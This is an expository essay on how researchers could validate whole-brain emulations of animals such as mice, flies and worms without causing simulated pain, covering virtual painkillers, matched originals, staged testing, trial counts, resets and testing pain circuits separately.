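Current wiring diagrams fail at the first step. Most come from electron microscopy, which, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, shows the shape of every synapse but very little about its receptors, its transmitter or the ion channels nearby. If two neurons had the same shape and connections but only one had opioid receptors, the images would not show the difference. They also report that models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve synapses, and it preserves molecular labels that could mark the receptors.

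Without this information, a modeller would have to guess where the drug acts, perhaps from average receptor maps of other animals. A wrong guess could leave pain untreated or weaken circuits that the real drug does not affect. The simulated drug would then add a new modelling error.

### Silencing the unpleasantness of pain

*An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu et al., 2018) provides the best evidence that researchers can silence pain affect alone. The team mounted miniature microscopes on the heads of nine mice and watched neurons in the basolateral amygdala while applying heat, cold and pinpricks to a hind paw. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these painful stimuli.

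To test what the neurons do, the researchers used mice engineered so that cells active during a series of pinpricks would produce an artificial receptor. They then silenced those cells with a drug that activates the receptor. The treated mice still detected painful stimuli and withdrew their paws as usual, but they spent less time attending to the paw and trying to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, control mice quickly learned to avoid both ends, while treated mice kept going back to them and stayed longer.

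The side effects were small in the team's tests. The treated mice behaved normally in a raised maze that measures anxiety. They found sugar water more rewarding when it was new, but developed a preference for it and licked it at the usual rate. The treatment is far more precise than an opioid. However, only about 6% of the imaged neurons responded to natural painful stimuli alone. Many of the neurons that responded to pain also responded to bad smells, bitter tastes, loud noise and other unpleasant things, so normal anxiety in a maze does not show that a treated mouse would still avoid bitter food.

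The same neurons would be hard to find in an emulation. They are mixed in with neurons that respond to sugar, so position alone does not identify them. Corder's team found them by hurting mice. Researchers could record the original brain during pinpricks before the scan, which would cause some real pain in order to prevent simulated pain. They could instead hurt the emulation once and see which neurons respond, but the safeguard is meant to prevent that. The neurons carry a genetic marker, but it labels cells for unpleasant experience in general, and most wiring diagrams do not record such markers.

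Targets chosen in a healthy animal might also be wrong for an injured one. After the team injured a nerve in some of the mice, a light touch activated many more of the pain-responsive neurons than before, and the mice reacted as if it hurt. The choice of connections matters as well as the choice of cells. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* reports that in animals with nerve injuries, inhibiting the amygdala's output to the prefrontal cortex reduced sensitivity to pain, but inhibiting its output to the anterior cingulate cortex increased aversion.

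The wrong test could hide such mistakes. Shriver and John (2021), in *Neuroethics and Animals*, note that many of the most common pain tests, such as flicking the tail away from heat, measure spinal reflexes. An emulation should show these reflexes whether or not the silencing has worked. As with the rats that had cingulate damage, a better test is whether the animal avoids a place where it was hurt.

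### Blocking pain at the simulated body

The third option is to leave the brain model unchanged and simulate a body whose nociceptors never fire, so the model receives no signals from them. The nearest medical equivalent is a local anaesthetic, which blocks nerve signals where it is applied. UCLA recommends local anaesthetics for some operations that damage the skin, but only alongside drugs that act on the whole body. A software block could cover every nociceptor at once.

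This method needs the least knowledge of the brain. It should also cause little of the sudden disruption that Otchy and colleagues found, because most nociceptors are quiet in a healthy, comfortable animal, so blocking them changes little of the brain's input. However, the emulation loses its protective reflexes along with its pain, and the block would not stop pain that reaches the brain by another route. Light touch caused pain-like behaviour in Corder's mice with nerve injuries. Some pain may also arise within the brain itself.

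| Method | What researchers need to know | Likely side effects | Pain that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drug | Receptor locations, binding and the response of each type of cell | Those of the real drug, such as changes in activity and appetite, plus any errors in the drug model | Some, depending on the dose |
| Silencing pain-affect neurons | Which neurons make pain unpleasant in this animal | Changed responses to other unpleasant things, and disruption of connected circuits | Any unpleasantness that other neurons produce |
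| Blocking input at the body | Which sensory inputs signal damage | Loss of protective reflexes | Pain from touch after nerve injury, or pain that starts in the brain |

### Could virtual painkillers be better than real ones?

Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers". This is probably true for a healthy emulated mouse with its nociceptors blocked. The block would not wear off, cause nausea or suppress the immune system, and it should disturb the rest of the brain less than any opioid does.

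The claim is harder to defend for pain that does not depend on nociceptors, because the programmer has to find the right signals inside the brain. Ars Technica suggests that anyone who knows enough to build a digital brain that can suffer should know enough to bypass its pain centres, but researchers could copy a brain from a scan without understanding what each part does. Corder's team needed live mice, painful stimuli and a purpose-built genetic method to find one group of pain neurons in one part of the brain.

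Researchers would also need to check that a virtual painkiller had worked. In the first experiment by Sturman and colleagues, every mouse got a perfect score on routine inspection after brain surgery, but close analysis of their faces showed that they were still in some pain. An emulated mouse may not have a face detailed enough to analyse. If researchers silenced the wrong neurons, the mouse could also stop showing pain in its behaviour while still feeling it.

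## Comparing with an original that has also been relieved of pain

The confounding problem arises because researchers compare a pain-free emulation with an animal that still feels pain. They could address it directly by relieving the animal's pain too. If a mouse gets the drug that the software simulates, or loses the use of the neurons that the software disables, any remaining difference between the mouse and the emulation should come from the model. An animal treated this way is a matched original.

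In the shock-box example, the untreated mouse avoided the shock on 80% of trials and its pain-free emulation on 52%. Suppose that before the scan, researchers also gave the mouse a painkiller and trained it for ten sessions in a second box with a second tone, and that it reached only 50%. The experiment now has four cells, one of them empty:

| | Pain present | Pain removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original mouse | 80% | 50% |
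| Emulation | Not run | 52% |

If the pain removal works, researchers can fill three of the cells without hurting the emulation, although filling the top left one hurts a real mouse. The three scores are enough to separate the difference D into R + E. The effect of removing pain, R, is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points, and the effect of errors in the model, E, is 52 − 50 = +2. The drug's side effects now count towards R rather than E, provided that the simulated drug reproduces them. If the drug makes the mouse restless and the simulated drug makes the emulation equally restless, both scores in the right-hand column rise together.

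An error of two points could easily be due to chance. If the mouse and the emulation each completed 100 independent test trials, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 7 points. Researchers can remove the emulation's share of this error by running it many times, but they would still need about 800 trials with treated mice for an 80% chance of detecting a true error of five points.

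### What the empty cell hides

A matched original is most useful if researchers compare whole learning curves. The slow learner described earlier also scored 52% after ten sessions, close to the treated mouse's 50%. But after three sessions the slow learner would be at 22%, while the treated mouse would be at about 39% and a faithful emulation at about 41%. Without the treated mouse, researchers would not know which curve to expect from an animal without pain.

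Even this comparison would fail to detect some errors. Suppose the emulation learns normally from being startled, but the scan missed all the synapses that carry pain signals to the circuits for avoidance learning. Those synapses would carry no signals while the pain was blocked, so the emulation would follow the treated mouse's curve throughout. If the pain came back, the mouse's curve would rise to 80%, while the emulation's would stay at 52%.

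Pain adds 30 points to the mouse's score. Filling the empty cell by adding the same 30 points to the emulation's 52%, for a total of 82%, assumes that pain has the same effect in the emulation as in the mouse, but the missing synapses would change that effect. Using the matched original therefore solves the confounding problem but not the coverage problem.

### Matched changes in flies

Making the same changes to the animal and the model can also strengthen validation, because each matched change is a perturbation test. The best example so far is the fly brain model on which Eon Systems built its embodied fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons. They took the wiring from a connectome and all but one of the other parameters from earlier work. The exception was the strength of a single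 synapse's effect on the next neuron.

Much of the testing was about feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The team activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted whether MN9 fired. They then bred flies in which light would activate the same neurons, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. It did for 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would lift it, and for four of the 95 that the model predicted would not.

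The silencing experiments are closer to pain removal. The model predicted that silencing any of six neuron types would weaken a fly's response to water, and in living flies, silencing five of the six did. The model also predicted that silencing any of five other types that respond to water would not weaken the response, and this was correct for four of them.

Of the model's 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the activation screen, in which activating most neurons caused no movement, the figure was 84%. Human Progress repeats a claim of 95%, which matches the screen alone (101 of 106), but always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87% of the neurons in that screen. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 neuron types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false positive. The wiring also mattered, since sugar-sensing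 neurons drove MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled.

The model did badly with some inhibitory neurons because all its neurons are silent until something drives them, which leaves an inhibitory neuron with nothing to suppress. In such a model, silencing the pain neurons of an animal that isn't in pain changes nothing, whereas a real brain may lose background input that it relies on, as the zebra finches did. If that happens, the treated animal would show a disruption that the emulation lacks, and researchers would be right to count the difference as a fault in the model.

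The model also wrongly predicted that flies could feed normally without a type of neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea neurons work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. Cells need a certain enzyme to process neuropeptides. When the researchers reduced that enzyme only in Usnea neurons, the flies behaved as though those neurons had been silenced.

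Researchers can also use matched changes to build a model. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) perturbed more than a dozen types of neuron in flies and studied how the flies' behaviour changed. They trained an artificial network on the results, making the matching perturbation in the network each time, so that each unit came to represent a real type of neuron. An emulation's builders could likewise fit their model to recordings from mice on painkillers, but they would need separate recordings to validate it.

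A newer fly model shows how much good results can hide. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the 2024 model's parameters, unchanged, to a connectome of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord. They wrote down the pass criteria for 15 known pathways before testing them, and also ran each test on a randomly rewired network. Seven pathways passed outright, including the responses to sugar and bitter tastes and one that triggers escape.

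At first, the model could not learn about a particular odour. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells for the fly's memory. In the model, each of two unrelated odours activated 68% of them, and training on one odour weakened the learned response to both equally. The team largely corrected this by scaling one class of synapse down to 15% of its original strength. The taste and escape tests could not have revealed the fault, because they did not require the model to learn.

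### Perturbation programmes in the worm

Worm researchers have gone furthest in measuring perturbations systematically. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports measurements of signals between pairs of neurons, including in mutants used to confirm the role of signalling outside synapses. This suggests a like-with-like comparison that doesn't involve pain. A worm model that contains only synapses should resemble a mutant with impaired signalling outside synapses more than it resembles a normal worm. If it resembles neither, the model has some other fault.

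Researchers now use these measurements as a standard for testing models. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) tests a model based on the worm's connectome against 23,264 measured pairs among 188 neurons in the head. The paper also uses these measurements to set the model's readout, which translates its activity into predicted responses, so agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on new data.

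Larger programmes are being planned. Collins, in *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, describes the proposed Worminator Project, which would record voltages in tens of thousands of worms while switching different combinations of neurons on and off with light. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a strain of worm that would suit such work because all its neurons carry both a light-sensitive switch and an indicator of activity. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes validating the resulting model by deleting an ion channel from it and comparing it with a worm genetically edited to lack the same channel. Researchers could test a pain-free emulation in the same way by removing the harm-detecting neurons from both the model and the worm.

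### Which animal can be the matched original

A mouse is harder to match than a worm, partly because individual mice differ more and researchers have to make all their recordings of the original before the scan. Collins expects researchers to study the activity of the first fully mapped mouse "prior to sacrifice". For a matched comparison, they would have to run each affected test twice, with and without pain relief. Even without this extra testing, datasets that combine structure and activity from one individual are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

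The order of the tests also matters. A mouse that has learned to avoid shocks in one box may learn faster in the next, regardless of the painkiller. Researchers can estimate this effect by training other mice in the opposite order, but they can't retest the original as if it had never been trained. They also can't use the original to measure drift. If the emulation runs without pain for six months, they can't compare it with the same mouse after six months without pain, because no living copy of that mouse remains.

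Other mice can replace the original in the comparison if the goal is a species-typical emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4). A group of treated mice is then better than a single animal, because its average is less noisy and the group can live without pain for as long as the emulation runs.

At level 5, where the emulation has to resemble its original more than any other animal, comparing it with a group of treated cage-mates is not enough. Suppose the cage-mates average 50% but range from 35% to 65%, and the original would have scored 64% with the same treatment. An emulation that scores 52% would be close to the group average but 12 points below the original. Researchers could estimate the original's treated score by taking its score with pain, 80%, and subtracting the average effect of pain relief in its cage-mates. But if that effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between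 mice, the estimate could be off by 20 points.

### Giving both the same treatment

The best virtual painkillers may be the hardest to match in a real animal, because no drug removes every pain signal throughout the body without affecting anything else. Animals born without working nociceptors come closer, but unlike the scanned mouse, they grew up without pain. For validation, researchers may therefore have to give the emulation a cruder treatment than they would choose for its welfare, with side effects and perhaps some remaining pain.

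Selective silencing might be easier to match. If researchers gave the original's pain-responsive neurons an artificial receptor, as Corder's team did, and then scanned the brain with expansion microscopy, the scan might show which cells carried the receptor. The software could then silence the same cells, and researchers wouldn't have to hurt the emulation to find them.

The treatments have to match in strength as well as in their targets. If the drug suppresses 80% of the labelled neurons' activity in the mouse and the software suppresses all of it, the mouse may keep some pain that the emulation lacks. The difference between them would then reflect both error in the model and the unequal treatment, a smaller version of the confounding problem.

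### Checking that the pain is gone

A matched comparison also assumes that the pain relief works in the emulation, and testing this seems to require pain. Suppose an emulated mouse keeps walking onto a hot plate. The pain relief may be working, or the emulation may never have been able to avoid heat. In an animal, researchers would withhold the painkiller and see whether the animal then avoided the plate. The same test in an emulation would mean running it without pain relief, which the safeguard forbids. If there is no other test, researchers cannot confirm that the safeguard works without first suspending it.

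When the software blocks pain at the simulated body, researchers can test the block without knowing whether the emulation's pain circuits are accurate. They can first run the body on its own, press its paw against the hot plate and check that every nociceptor's output stays at zero. Then they can connect the brain and run the emulation twice from the same state, with the same random numbers, once with the plate hot and once with it cool. They would have to hold the signals from ordinary temperature sensors constant, because those sensors also respond to the plate. If heat can then reach the brain only through the nociceptors, every spike will be the same in both runs. Identical runs would mean that the heat caused the emulation no pain. The test would miss only pain that begins within the brain.

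Silencing pain affect is harder to check, because the damage signals still enter the brain. Researchers can verify in the software that the chosen neurons are inactive, but evidence that this removes the unpleasantness has to come from animals. If mice with the same neurons silenced stop avoiding places where they were hurt, the treatment should also work in an accurate emulation. But researchers cannot fully test whether the emulation's circuits for pain affect are accurate while the pain is off. A mistake in the scan might even give the emulation a pathway for unpleasantness that the mouse lacks.

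The forbidden run, without pain relief, would help less than it appears to. An emulated mouse might ignore the hot plate because its pain circuits do not work, in which case it is a bad copy but probably does not suffer. Worse, it might feel the burn and be unable to show it. Turning off the pain relief would not rule this out, because such a mouse would still ignore the plate. A change in behaviour would not prove that the emulation had suffered either.

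Internal activity would be a better guide. Using the animal half of the two-by-two design, researchers could record the amygdala and cingulate cortex of mice with and without pain relief and learn to tell the two patterns apart. Software could then stop the emulation as soon as its activity began to resemble that of the untreated mice. This would work best for an accurate emulation, since pain in a faulty one might produce a pattern that no mouse has ever shown. Researchers would still have to switch pain on, at least briefly, to find out whether the software detects pain in this particular emulation.

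## Testing in stages

If researchers have to switch pain on at some point, they can limit it through staged validation, which means testing in a fixed order and introducing pain late, briefly or only in simpler systems. Each stage has an entry condition that the model must meet first and a stop condition that ends the stage early. For example, an emulated mouse that cannot find food in a painless maze would never reach the tests that involve pain, because researchers would already know that the model was wrong.

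### Which milestones could keep pain

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom sets out a sequence of milestones. The early ones include ground-truth models, which are cases where researchers already know the right answer and can check scans and simulations against it. Partial emulations follow, such as a retina or a circuit from the visual cortex. The first whole animal is a worm or another species with a fixed nervous system, followed by an invertebrate that can learn, such as a snail or an insect, then a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. Sandberg and Bostrom left ethics aside and expected researchers to prove their methods on small brains before scaling them up.

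The sequence also helps decide where to allow pain, because the case for sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) mostly gets stronger at later stages. An isolated retina has no pain circuits, and the difficult choices start with whole animals.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to design precautions around. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly change its status. Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as candidates, and nematode worms, insect larvae and gastropods such as snails as investigation priorities. He would also accept signs of pain in a neuron-by-neuron emulation as evidence of pain if the same signs count as evidence in the animal.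 Unlike a language model, such an emulation has not learned from human writing what people find convincing.

On this classification, researchers could provisionally leave pain in an emulated worm but should be more careful with an adult fly. They could also emulate a fly larva before the adult. Larvae roll over to escape a hot probe, so researchers could test the circuit that runs from nociceptors to the escape movement in an animal for which the case for sentience is weaker. Larval zebrafish are harder to classify, because Birch thinks the early life stages of vertebrates need more study.

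### The evidence on worms and insects

Worms appear to weigh danger against food. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes experiments in which worms had to cross a harmful barrier of copper ions or fructose to reach an odour that signals food. They crossed more readily when the odour was stronger, the barrier was weaker or they had not eaten for a few hours. But in some cases the decision needs only three neurons, with two sensory neurons sending competing signals to a third. Brown and Birch found no sign that the worm represents the food or the danger as things in the world, so they consider the behaviour weak evidence of sentience, though they do not rule sentience out.

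The same paper finds better evidence in bumblebees. The bees chose between a feeder at room temperature and a hot one, and more of them chose the hot one when it offered much sweeter sugar water. They had to choose where to land before feeling the heat or tasting the sugar, so they must have relied on memory. In a follow-up, bees made the same choices when the feeders were empty, though only ten were tested.

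*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* adds self-protection to the list, and concludes that bees, wasps and ants now meet five of eight criteria for pain. The review *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* found evidence in insects for all six of its behavioural criteria, but no evidence that insects prefer painkillers. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) describes an experiment that offered injured bees plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. Bees with a clip squeezing one leg did not shift their preference towards the morphine, and neither did bees with part of a leg amputated. This is only weak evidence against pain, because a drug that relieves pain in mammals might not do so in bees.

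Counting how many criteria for sentience are met can also mislead. Mason and Lavery (2022) point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that many supposed signs of sentience, including withdrawal, apparent emotion and weaker reactions after analgesia, occur in plants, in spinal cords disconnected from the brain, or in people who are unaware.

The evidence therefore justifies treating worms and adult insects differently without settling whether either feels pain. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* concerns circuits that a more complete fly emulation would contain. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* that the possibility of insect pain should already change how researchers treat living insects. Limiting potentially painful runs would be sensible even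 for worms, because a laboratory that wrongly assumes worms feel no pain could repeat the mistake in thousands of copies.

### Stages within one emulation

For a mouse, researchers would need to test a single emulation in stages. The following plan is an illustration, and a laboratory would have to choose its own percentages and limits.

| Stage | What researchers run | Enter when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
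| No noxious input | Tests of vision, hearing and movement lasting seconds, with pain circuits intact | The software passes verification | Activity in pain-related regions rises without explanation |
| Pain-free whole runs | Days in a simulated cage, with pain removed | Responses in the painless tests match the original's | The emulation has seizures or stops eating |
| Graded return | Pain signals at 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of normal strength | Behaviour matches that of animals given the same pain removal | Responses differ clearly from those of real mice |
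| Full function | Pain signals at normal strength, for two seconds at a time | Responses at 50% match | The result is precise enough, or the model has clearly failed |

The first stage avoids the confounding problem because researchers have not removed anything from the emulation. If the original was comfortable during its recordings and nothing hurts the emulation, any difference between the two comes from chance or from the model. Researchers could play a tone the original had learned to fear, to check whether the memory survived the scan. The tone would cause no pain, though it might frighten the emulation. The runs have to be short because a faulty scan could cause pain without any injury.

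An emulation that lives in a simulated cage for days will eventually hurt itself, so the second stage requires removing its pain and comparing it with a matched original.

The third stage can expose the hidden errors described in the coverage problem while risking less pain than a full-strength test. If the emulation reacts three times too strongly to pain signals, a signal at 10% of normal strength should produce the reaction that a mouse has at 30%. Researchers would find the fault before running the emulation at full strength. This works less well if a circuit responds sharply but only above some threshold, because weak signals would not reveal how it behaves there.

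### Switches, saved states and resets

Researchers can restore pain signals gradually by raising a multiplier on every nociceptor's output from 0 to 1. Adjusting the signals in the simulated body disturbs the brain least. If researchers have instead silenced neurons inside the brain, they should restore pain in a copy saved beforehand, since other cells may have adjusted to the silencing.

The switch is also a security risk. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. A laboratory could keep the version with working pain circuits off any network and delete those circuits from the copies it shares.

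Researchers can save a complete record of the emulation at one moment, apply a painful stimulus for two seconds and then load the saved state, which removes anything the emulation learned from the pain. A living mouse that has had one shock expects the next, so researchers who give it 96 shocks are testing an increasingly experienced animal. If they reset an emulated mouse before each shock, they can test its response to a first shock 96 times, which is impossible with a living mouse.

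The original mouse, however, could receive its first shock only once. Researchers must therefore either take the reference data from the first trials of many mice or give the emulation the original's whole sequence of shocks without resetting it.

### How much pain a measurement needs

Imagine that researchers want to know how often the emulated mouse pulls its paw off a hot plate within two seconds. If the true rate is p and they want to estimate it to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of independent trials they need is approximately

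n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so using that value gives a sample size that is large enough whatever p turns out to be. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 trials. At two seconds each, they add up to about 192 seconds of possible pain.

If researchers are confident that the rate is near 80%, they need about 62 trials, or 124 seconds. Halving the margin to five points requires four times as many trials as the first calculation, or nearly 13 minutes of possible pain. The original's rate is also uncertain, and if it too comes from 96 trials, the margin for the difference between the two rates is about 14 points.

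Running 96 copies at once or speeding up the software would shorten the experiment but not the total simulated time in pain. A stop condition can reduce that total. If real mice withdraw on 80% of trials, the chance that an accurate emulation would fail to withdraw five times in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Researchers who see five failures at the start can stop after ten seconds and look for the fault.

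The calculation assumes independent trials, and rerunning one saved state does not provide them. If the software uses the same random numbers each time, all 96 runs will be identical, and researchers will have caused 192 seconds of possible pain to learn what the first two seconds told them. New random noise helps, but the runs still share a starting point. A mouse that was asleep in the saved state will be asleep at the start of every run. If researchers make m runs from each saved state, and ρ is the correlation between runs from the same state, n runs are worth about

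n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ at 0.2, 96 noisy runs from one state are worth about five. Eight runs from each of 12 states are worth 40, and one run from each of 96 unrelated states is worth the full 96.

Researchers could collect varied starting states without causing any pain. If they saved the emulation once an hour for four days during the pain-free stage, they would have 96 states, although consecutive ones might be somewhat alike. They would need to test the real mice in a similar mixture of states. Exact reruns are useful for tracing a bug, but if the software records every neuron during the first run, engineers can study the recording instead of repeating the pain.

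### Humane endpoints and dose trials

Animal laboratories already use stop conditions called humane endpoints. These are signs, chosen in advance, at which researchers treat an animal, end the procedure or kill the animal to prevent further suffering. Common examples are a set loss of body weight or a tumour of a certain size. The European directive on laboratory animals requires researchers to replace death as an endpoint with earlier, humane ones as far as possible. Humane endpoints depend on signs people can see, which may appear long after suffering begins. Software that monitors an emulation for pain-like activity could stop the emulation within milliseconds.

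Restoring pain in stages resembles the early trials of a new drug. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and if two or more do, the researchers stop raising the dose. A validation team would need a different rule for when to stop, because it is testing accuracy as well as safety. An emulation that showed no reaction to pain at any strength would pass a rule designed only to limit harm, even though its pain circuits were wrong.

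Drug trials also show that a drug tolerated by one species can seriously harm another. In 2006, six volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six became critically ill. Researchers now often give a new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the others. A team testing an emulation could likewise run one painful trial and examine the recording before running the other 95.

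### What small animals and short runs leave out

Success with a worm or fly is good evidence for methods that a mouse emulation would also use, such as the software that turns scans into wiring diagrams. It is much weaker evidence about pain, because flies have no amygdala or cingulate cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying worms, flies and larval zebrafish in detail to learn which biological features an emulation needs, but a feature that makes no difference in a worm may still matter in a mouse. They also expect recordings of single cells to cover only a limited part of larger brains for the foreseeable future. Reference data will therefore be least complete for the mammals whose pain most needs testing.

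Two-second runs can test whether a mouse withdraws its paw, but not whether it avoids the place where it was hurt the next day, which is the better test of pain affect. To test that, researchers could apply two seconds of pain, switch the pain off and let the emulation run for another day without a reset. Doing this 96 times would still involve only 192 seconds of pain, but it would also involve 96 days of simulated life with a memory of the pain, and perhaps with fear.

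No brief test can reproduce chronic pain, which doctors usually define in people as pain lasting more than three months. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* describes a possible substitute in ants, which can become oversensitive to both harmless and harmful stimuli. Researchers could study such slow changes in an emulated insect before an emulated mouse. But the more an insect's response resembles chronic pain, the harder it is to justify leaving pain in the emulation.

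### Whether a reset undoes the harm

Some of the harm of pain comes afterwards, through fear, injury and bad memories, and a reset can remove all of these. But if the emulation was in pain for two seconds, a reset cannot change that. A patient who gets a memory-blocking drug instead of an anaesthetic still suffers during the operation.

Sandberg told Live Science that the ability to stop, delete and restore emulations "confuses many ethical systems". He thought that losing only the memories since the last backup might be less bad than an ordinary death. The same article leaves open whether an emulated person could rightly volunteer for very painful experiments, knowing that a backup would replace the suffering copy. An emulated mouse cannot volunteer, and under Birch's framework its suffering would be gratuitous unless the research was defensible and researchers had taken proportionate steps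 to prevent it. Resets may count as one of those steps, but researchers would still need to justify the 192 seconds.

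## Testing pain circuits separately from the rest of the brain

Resets and short runs limit the pain in a complete emulation but do not eliminate it. Compartmental testing aims to do better by validating the pain circuits and the rest of the brain separately. If a part cannot suffer on its own, researchers can send it full-strength pain signals for any length of time.

### Cut, feed, compare and join

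For a mouse, the procedure might go like this:

1. **Cut.** Researchers choose a boundary, such as the one between the spinal cord and the brain, and list every signal that crosses it. Some axons carry damage signals up to the brain, while others carry commands and inhibition down.
2. **Feed.** They run the model spinal cord alone. Recordings from a real mouse replace the missing parts, so the cord receives the spikes that the animal's nociceptors and brain sent during an injury.
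3. **Compare.** They check whether the neurons that project from the model cord to the brain fire as they did in the animal.
4. **Join.** After testing the brain in the same way, they connect the two parts. They replace one recording at a time with the output of the neighbouring model, and repeat the comparison after each change.

A pain-free emulation never runs its circuits for processing damage. Testing the spinal cord separately runs the cord's circuits at full strength, while the model brain could receive only signals recorded from a comfortable mouse.

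### Could a part suffer?

The main reason to think that an isolated spinal cord feels nothing comes from people with severed cords. Their legs may still pull away from a pinch they do not feel, through spinal reflexes like those Shriver and John describe in animals. However, their reports come from the brain, so they show only that no pain reaches the brain. To conclude that the cord itself feels nothing, one must assume that suffering requires something the cord lacks.

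That assumption seems reasonable for a small circuit that filters and relays signals, but less so for a larger part that includes regions involved in the unpleasantness of pain. If researchers gave an accurate model of a mouse's amygdala the same inputs that the real one receives when the mouse is hurt, the model would produce the same spikes. If suffering consists in what those neurons do, the test would recreate it. But if suffering also requires the amygdala and the rest of the brain to influence each other, the test would be harmless, because the model's output only goes into a file. Functionalism is compatible with both views because it leaves open how many of a mind's parts have to be present. Testing circuits separately is therefore safest for the spinal cord and most doubtful for the circuits that make pain unpleasant.

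### Koene's argument for smaller problems

The neuroscientist Randal Koene has a technical reason for dividing the brain. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he criticised the 2008 roadmap for concentrating on brain structure and neglecting system identification, which means using an unknown system's inputs and outputs to work out what it does. He proposes choosing a piece of brain, deciding which signals matter, and finding the function that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. An engineer studying a computer chip similarly measures its voltages and ignores its heat.

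Koene's example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which describes a piece of brain with a Volterra expansion. For a single input x, measured in short time bins, the output is

y(t) = k₀ + Σᵢ k₁(i) x(t − i) + Σᵢⱼ k₂(i, j) x(t − i) x(t − j) + …

Here k₁(i) is the effect of a spike that arrived i bins ago, and k₂(i, j) is the extra effect of two spikes that arrived i and j bins ago. With a memory of 100 bins, there are 100 single terms and 5,050 pairs to estimate. Ten inputs to the same box would give 500,500 pairs, while ten boxes with one input each would give only 50,500 in total. Using separate boxes is valid only if their inputs do not interact inside the brain, because the model omits the terms for those interactions.

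The formula also shows why the inputs have to include pain. If an injury makes nociceptors fire in rapid bursts, researchers can't work out how the spikes in a burst combine from recordings without such bursts. A box fitted only to inputs and outputs is a simulation rather than an emulation.

Koene expected validation to be difficult if researchers chose small pieces arbitrarily, and suggested starting with a retina or a very small animal. He had doubts about the worm, whose neurons do not spike and differ so much from one another that he compared them to 302 separate brain regions. He thought the fruit fly was a better choice.

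### A success in the fly's visual system

The best example of a part that works alone has since come from the fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that detect motion. They took the wiring from a connectome and set the 734 unknown parameters by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

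The boundary here is unusually convenient because the input is light falling on the eye, so researchers can show the same pattern to a fly and to the model without recording any incoming axons. A trained decoder reads the model's output. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, and the decoder sees only one instant of activity at a time, so the model neurons have to make that comparison. This addresses a possible concern that the decoder does the computation, as in the digital sphinx.

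The team trained 50 versions and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark, and identified T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors. But individual versions could be wrong. In one group of versions, a type of T4 neuron responded to upward motion, as it does in flies, while in another group it responded to downward motion. The second group performed the training task almost as well as the first. Recording that one neuron type in a real fly is enough to reject the second group, which also corrects the predictions for two types of neuron that send it input.

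A later stress test found faults that the original comparisons had missed. Flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of brightness gradients, and this response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would reproduce it. Three versions did so for one orientation of the pattern, three others did so for the second orientation, and none did for both. Silencing T4 and T5 also affected the versions differently. In 40 of them, the tested response to motion survived in at most two of eight video clips, while the other ten kept more of it. An emulated part can therefore match many experiments and still respond wrongly to a new stimulus or lesion.

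### Models of pain in the spinal cord

Models of the dorsal horn, the region of the spinal cord that processes touch and pain signals before relaying them to the brain, come closest to this, though nobody has tested a pain circuit as thoroughly. In *Multiscale computer model of the spinal dorsal horn*, Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022) used the firing rates of sensory nerve fibres as the input and those of projection neurons as the output. A search algorithm adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the output matched measurements across a range of mechanical stimuli. When the team then weakened inhibition and deleted particular types of neuron, the model's output changed as it does in real circuits. But very different combinations of synaptic strengths reproduced the measurements equally well.

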